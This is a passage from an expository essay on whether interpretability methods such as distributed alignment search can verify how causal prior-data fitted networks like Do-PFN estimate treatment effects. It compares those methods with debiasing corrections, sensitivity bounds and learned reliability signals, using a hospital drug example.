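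The network's representation of the graph may also be spread across the table. Do-PFN computes vectors for a thousand rows, or for several thousand cells if it has cell tokens, and each might hold a small part of the evidence. Swapping a single vector could then fail even if the hypothesis is true. A better first attempt would apply the same rotation to every context vector and swap the same coordinates in each. This is feasible because the two versions match row by row outside the gene column. The context's activations don't depend on the query, so after one swap the researcher can query the network about any number of patients.

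The number of coordinates is also unknown, and the original search method requires a separate run for each number tried. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the number during the search. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the coordinate's value comes from the source.

A swap in an early layer may need to be repeated in several consecutive layers, because later layers can read the unchanged gene column again and undo it. A swap in a late layer may act on the finished estimate, which the second base table would reveal.

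### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a serious objection to causal abstraction. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the alignment can be any reversible function and not just a rotation, it can match any algorithm perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible function can then identify the base and source inputs from their activations and, for each pair, choose new activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

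This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. A flexible alignment matched a simple algorithm for this task to models with random weights with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though those models can't do the task. In the severity experiment, a flexible alignment could likewise find the graph itself and steer an untrained network's output to −0.14.

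Restricting the alignment to rotations removes most of this freedom. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Rotations can still mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They may also miss information about the causal graph that the network encodes in a curved form or one that varies with the input table. The dilemma in the paper's title is that there is no principled way to decide how flexible the alignment should be without an assumption about how networks encode information.

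Testing on unfamiliar cases is a partial answer. Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training. In the severity experiment, it would make sense to reserve the tables with exchanged recovery rates for testing and fit the rotation on the rest. A rotation that had only learned to lower answers by 0.24 would then fail.

Researchers should also run the same search on networks that can't contain the two-step procedure, such as an untrained copy and a network trained only on processes in which severity is a confounder. The second network should learn to give +0.10 for both gene columns. If the search finds an equally good alignment in either network, a good score in the main network is weak evidence that it contains the procedure.

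### Several explanations for one network

Many explanations can satisfy even strict criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks, which let them check a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of this network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest, and each part had on average 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect alignments with the network, including some for each algorithm.

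The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to about 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, though the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Do-PFN trains on many different processes, which might reduce the number of alignments too, but that would be a long extrapolation from results on six logic gates.

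Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it. Finding the same representation of the causal graph in several places would not count against the two-step hypothesis, since a network can store it more than once, but it would be a problem if a different algorithm that doesn't represent a graph passed the same test.

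The best protection is to state the rival algorithms beforehand and score each one on the same swaps. This is practical in the severity experiment because the rivals predict different numbers. But a good score would favour the two-step algorithm only over the rivals tested.

### Patches that create unnatural activations

An interchange intervention combines parts of two runs, and the result may be something the network never normally computes. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of 1.41 from the origin. They also measured this kind of divergence in three common methods, including distributed alignment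 search.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later layers. It is misleading if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a *hidden pathway*. They construct a small network in which one unit is zero for every natural input. A patch meant to turn class B into class A raises that unit to 0.5 for one of the inputs, and this alone changes the classification. The patch appears to confirm the researcher's theory of how the network identifies class A, but the network never classifies natural inputs that way.

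A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the divergence and testing patches in many contexts. They also penalize the alignment search for moving activations away from the average for natural inputs with the intended values. In a language model, a light penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a separate synthetic test, a search guided only by a modified version of the penalty had a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual search, and both were more than 99% accurate. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

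The severity experiment has an advantage here because every patched run has an unpatched counterpart. When the researcher swaps activations from the mediator version into the confounder version, the model should behave as it does on the unpatched mediator version of the same table. She can compare the activations in these two runs at every later layer and check whether the patch activates units that are inactive in the unpatched runs of both versions.

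Some mismatch will remain after the swap, because the activations will combine a belief that severity is a mediator with a gene column that is strong evidence against it. No real table would produce that combination. The contradiction is much milder in swaps between two uncertain tables, such as those with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.4. If the estimates still move by the predicted amount in these swaps, a hidden pathway is a less plausible explanation.

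## What knowing the internal procedure would add to trust

Suppose the thousand patients in the severity table come from one hospital, whose managers must decide whether to give everyone the drug. They run a causal PFN on the records and get an estimated effect of +0.076. If severity is a mediator, the true effect is −0.14, and giving everyone the drug would harm patients.

The managers might never find out that the estimate was wrong, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug, so no single record can reveal the error. A prediction of next week's admissions, by contrast, can be checked against next week's count. Once everyone takes the drug, recovery will fall from 65% to 58%, but the managers could put this down to an unusually sick group of patients. A randomised trial would settle the matter, but if the managers had one, they wouldn't need the network. Real data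 with known effects are scarce, which Robertson and colleagues give as a reason for testing mainly on simulations. They also acknowledge that Do-PFN depends on its prior capturing the complexity of real causal processes.

A network that is well calibrated on simulated data can still mislead the managers. Suppose severity is a confounder, and the effect is therefore positive, in 90% of the simulated tables that match the hospital's. A network that gives a positive effect a probability of 90% is then perfectly calibrated on those tables. But in hospitals where staff grade severity after the first dose, the answer it favours could be wrong every time.

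Robertson and colleagues hope that work on Do-PFN's internals will provide "an improved sense of transparency and trust". A sense of trust helps the managers only if it is stronger for more reliable estimates, so the value of an inspection depends on which wrong estimates it would expose.

### What a readable graph belief would allow

If experiments had confirmed that this network uses the averaging form of the two-step procedure, and users could read its graph belief, they would see a probability of 0.9 that severity is a confounder in the hospital's table. Averaging the two possible effects with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the estimate of +0.076.

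A doctor who knows that nurses graded severity two days after the first dose could now object to the belief. Setting it to zero would change the estimate to −0.14. Without access to the belief, she would see only the estimate and perhaps a wide distribution around it, which could also come from noisy outcomes or too few patients.

Researchers can also test the mechanism without knowing the true effect, which they would need to test accuracy. Activation swaps compare the network with a proposed algorithm, so researchers can run them on the hospital's own records. This is probably the best reason to verify the mechanism, though the result of a swap is simple to predict only when a few known formulas cover the possible graphs.

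### Where the argument weakens

The network could follow the two-step procedure and still infer the wrong graph. Here the table fits both graphs equally well, so the belief of 0.9 comes from the proportions in the simulator. Reading that belief doesn't make the effect identifiable. The managers could learn from it that the estimate rests on the simulator's assumptions, but only if they also know what the belief would have been without the data, because a belief of 0.9 inferred from strong evidence looks the same as one taken from the prior.

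A transformer that maps data directly to an effect could be accurate and calibrated without an explicit graph. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. This comparison supports trusting an opaque transformer only where it has passed similar tests on real effects, and such tests are scarce. Knowing the mechanism is therefore most valuable where researchers can't test the estimates directly.

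Even if researchers confirm a mechanism on simulated tables, the model may compute its estimates differently on hospital records, which have missing entries, rounded values and rare combinations of illnesses. Repeating the swaps on the real records would reduce this worry, but the alignments could still be too flexible and the activations unnatural.

Three recent studies offer assurances that don't depend on knowing how the network reaches its answer.

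### Correcting the pull of the prior

The network's training data could make it adjust too little. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) study this risk for average effects in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*. They ask whether a PFN's uncertainty about the ATE comes to match that of an efficient standard estimator as the table grows, a property called *frequentist consistency*.

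Melnychuk and colleagues measured the confounding in a dataset as the ATE minus the raw comparison, after scaling the outcome to a standard deviation of 1. They drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from each of the priors of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. In most of these datasets the confounding was close to zero, so the raw comparison was nearly right. A network trained on such data may give estimates that are too close to the raw comparison, which they call *prior-induced confounding bias*. In the confounder version of the severity table, the ATE and the raw comparison differ by 0.24, or about 0.5 standard deviations of recovery. That is as large as the difference in the synthetic benchmark they chose for its strong confounding.

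More data may not reduce the bias quickly enough. Four times as many patients would halve the width of a typical interval, but if the bias shrinks by only 30%, the interval will miss the true effect more often than before. This is indirect evidence about any particular estimate, however, because the exact size of the bias in a PFN's answer is intractable, as Melnychuk and colleagues note.

Their remedy uses the network's errors on the observed patients to correct its estimate. In its simplest form, the corrected ATE is

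$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\mu_1(x_i)-\mu_0(x_i)+\frac{t_i-\pi(x_i)}{\pi(x_i)\big(1-\pi(x_i)\big)}\big(y_i-\mu_{t_i}(x_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and $\pi$ is the predicted probability of treatment. The last term gives more weight to errors on patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them.

Suppose a network predicts that 80% of mild patients and 50% of severe ones will recover, with or without the drug, so it estimates an effect of zero. Among the 100 treated mild patients, 90% actually recovered, so the prediction was 10 points too low. Among the 100 untreated severe patients, 40% recovered, so it was 10 points too high. Each of these patients had a 20% chance of receiving the treatment they did, so each error is weighted by five. Averaged over all 1000 patients, the correction is $(100\times5\times0.10+100\times5\times0.10)/1000=0.10$,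 which raises the estimated effect from zero to +0.10.

Melnychuk and colleagues apply the correction to many plausible versions of the functions $\mu$ and $\pi$ to get a full distribution for the ATE. A PFN gives a separate distribution for each patient rather than a distribution over whole functions, so they build these versions by repeatedly simulating new data and updating the predictions.

The theorem behind the method requires the product of the errors in $\mu$ and $\pi$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. It also requires limits on how extreme and how flexible the functions can be. When Melnychuk and colleagues checked the first condition for TabPFN on synthetic data, the scaled product fell at first but rose again beyond about 5,000 training rows. They attribute the rise to poor estimates of treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1, and consider current PFNs mainly useful for medium-sized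 datasets.

Melnychuk and colleagues also tested the method on 77 benchmark datasets, with ten runs on each, and counted how often each version's uncertainty came closest to that of the standard estimator. With TabPFN, two corrected versions came closest in 33% and 38% of the runs, against 15% and 14% for their uncorrected counterparts. With CausalPFN at one common setting, the uncorrected version came closest in 54%, against 19% and 27% for two corrected ones. They suggest that CausalPFN needed little correction because these datasets resemble its prior and because it was trained on outcomes both with and without treatment. The correction is therefore most useful when the network is miscalibrated, and the managers may not know whether it is.

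A more serious limit is that the method assumes the recorded covariates remove all confounding and that the hospital measured them before treatment. If severity is a mediator and the treatment probabilities are accurate, the formula still returns +0.10 whatever outcome predictions it starts from, even if the network had correctly estimated −0.14. Melnychuk and colleagues leave Do-PFN out of their analysis because its prior includes unidentifiable effects, which they say makes it overestimate uncertainty. Applying the correction to Do-PFN would require treatment probabilities from another model, and it would replace Do-PFN's uncertainty about the graph with the assumption that adjustment is right.

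### Bounds for confounders nobody recorded

Doctors may have prescribed the drug partly based on patients' frailty, which the hospital never recorded. Causal sensitivity analysis measures how strong such a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a PFN to do this analysis in one pass.

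The user chooses a sensitivity level $\Gamma$. In the model mainly tested, learning the hidden factor can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most $\Gamma$. At $\Gamma=1$ there is no hidden confounding. At $\Gamma=1.4$, a mild patient's chance of getting the drug, 20% on average, could range from 15% to 26% depending on her frailty.

The bounds follow from the worst cases. Of the treated mild patients, 10% failed to recover. At $\Gamma=1.4$, up to $1.4\times10\%=14\%$ of the *untreated* mild patients might have failed to recover had they taken the drug. Repeating this calculation for each group, and ignoring sampling error, gives these bounds on the ATE:

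| Sensitivity level $\Gamma$ | Lowest ATE | Highest ATE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 1.2 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 1.4 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.25 |

The drug's apparent benefit is therefore robust only to hidden confounding weaker than $\Gamma=1.4$. The hospital's doctors would have to judge whether frailty could matter that much, because it can't be determined from the table.

Javurek and colleagues considered training a network to predict the effect itself and taking an interval from its output, but rejected this because data can at most determine the bounds, and the distribution of the effect between them comes entirely from the prior. This is a fair criticism of relying on Do-PFN's wide distributions when there may be hidden confounding, though their width is still a useful warning. An explicit $\Gamma$ makes the assumption about hidden confounding visible, so a doctor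 can dispute it without knowing the network's internals.

The network trained on 10,000 synthetic datasets of 1,024 rows. On new synthetic data, its 90% intervals contained the correct upper bound 90.3% of the time and the correct lower bound 89.5% of the time. These rates don't measure how often the bounds contain the true effect, which depends on whether the chosen $\Gamma$ is large enough. The typical error was about 0.27 on a normalised scale. If that scale sets the standard deviation of the outcome to 1, the error in a single bound on one group's recovery rate would be about 13 percentage points, which is more than the drug's apparent effect. Averaging over many patients may reduce this error.

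Javurek and colleagues did not test the network on real data, and they warn that its bounds may be miscalibrated if the prior is a poor match. Users could also report only a favourable $\Gamma$, so they recommend showing the whole curve.

The method assumes that treatment doesn't influence the recorded covariates, so it gives no protection if severity is a mediator. In that case, the bounds exclude the true effect of −0.14 even at $\Gamma=2$.

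### Reliability signals alongside the estimate

Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, trained a network called TCPFN to attach warnings to its estimates. TCPFN works on panel data, which follow the same units over time, such as daily measurements of each patient. For each treatment and outcome, an extra output module called the *judgment head* estimates the probability that there is no effect, the strength of confounding, whether the effect is identifiable and how much of it passes through a mediator. It also classifies the process as direct, confounded, mediated or feedback.

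This looks like the readable belief that the managers want, but the effect estimate may not depend on it, just as TabPFN-CFM's estimate may not depend on its predicted graph. The prior includes a "confounded" class of simulated processes, in which hidden causes produce a strong association even though there is no effect. For this class, Talupula and Sharma trained only the judgment head and not the effect estimate. A user who ignored the warning could therefore get a misleading number.

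On 1,000 synthetic datasets from the training prior, the judgment head detected the absence of an effect with 94% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99. It learned to do this only after Talupula and Sharma added processes in which treatment and outcome are unrelated. They also report that the head classified processes correctly 68% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. But 25% is too low a baseline, because half of the test datasets belong to the combined "confounded" class, so always choosing that class would score 50%. The final released network scored 60%.

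Talupula and Sharma call the signals learned heuristics, point out that data patterns alone can't establish identifiability, and advise against using the signals for high-stakes decisions without domain validation. In the prior's "confounded" class, strong hidden confounding always comes with an effect of exactly zero. Frailty could instead make a real but small benefit look large, and Talupula and Sharma acknowledge that the network may not have been trained on that pattern. They haven't tested the signals on structures outside the training prior. TCPFN also does little better than chance at predicting the direction of an effect at a particular time, which would rule it out for deciding when to give the drug.

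### What each check would catch at the hospital

| Problem with the estimate | Verified, readable graph belief | One-step correction | Sensitivity bounds | Reliability signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses graded severity after the first dose | A doctor could see the wrong assumption and reject it | Misses it and returns +0.10 | Miss it, since they assume severity came first | Might suggest mediation, but this table can't settle it |
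| Unrecorded frailty influenced prescriptions | Helps only if the network represents hidden causes | Misses it | Show how strong the influence must be to remove the benefit | Might help if the pattern resembles the training data |
| The network adjusts too little for severity | The belief may look right while the estimate is wrong | Fixes it if treatment probabilities are accurate | Not designed to detect it | Not designed to detect it |
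| The records differ from all simulated data | Researchers could repeat the swaps on these records | Uses the hospital's outcomes to correct predictions, if its assumptions hold | May be miscalibrated | Untested |

The correction and the bounds both depend on severity coming before treatment. A readable graph belief could expose that assumption, but the hospital can check it by looking up the dates in its records, without inspecting any activations. If the dates rule out the mediator graph, the managers could use a network that accepts causal knowledge as input, such as the one Reuter and colleagues built. Reading the graph belief would help most when a table has dozens of columns and nobody knows which dates to check, because it could show which assumptions the estimate depends on.
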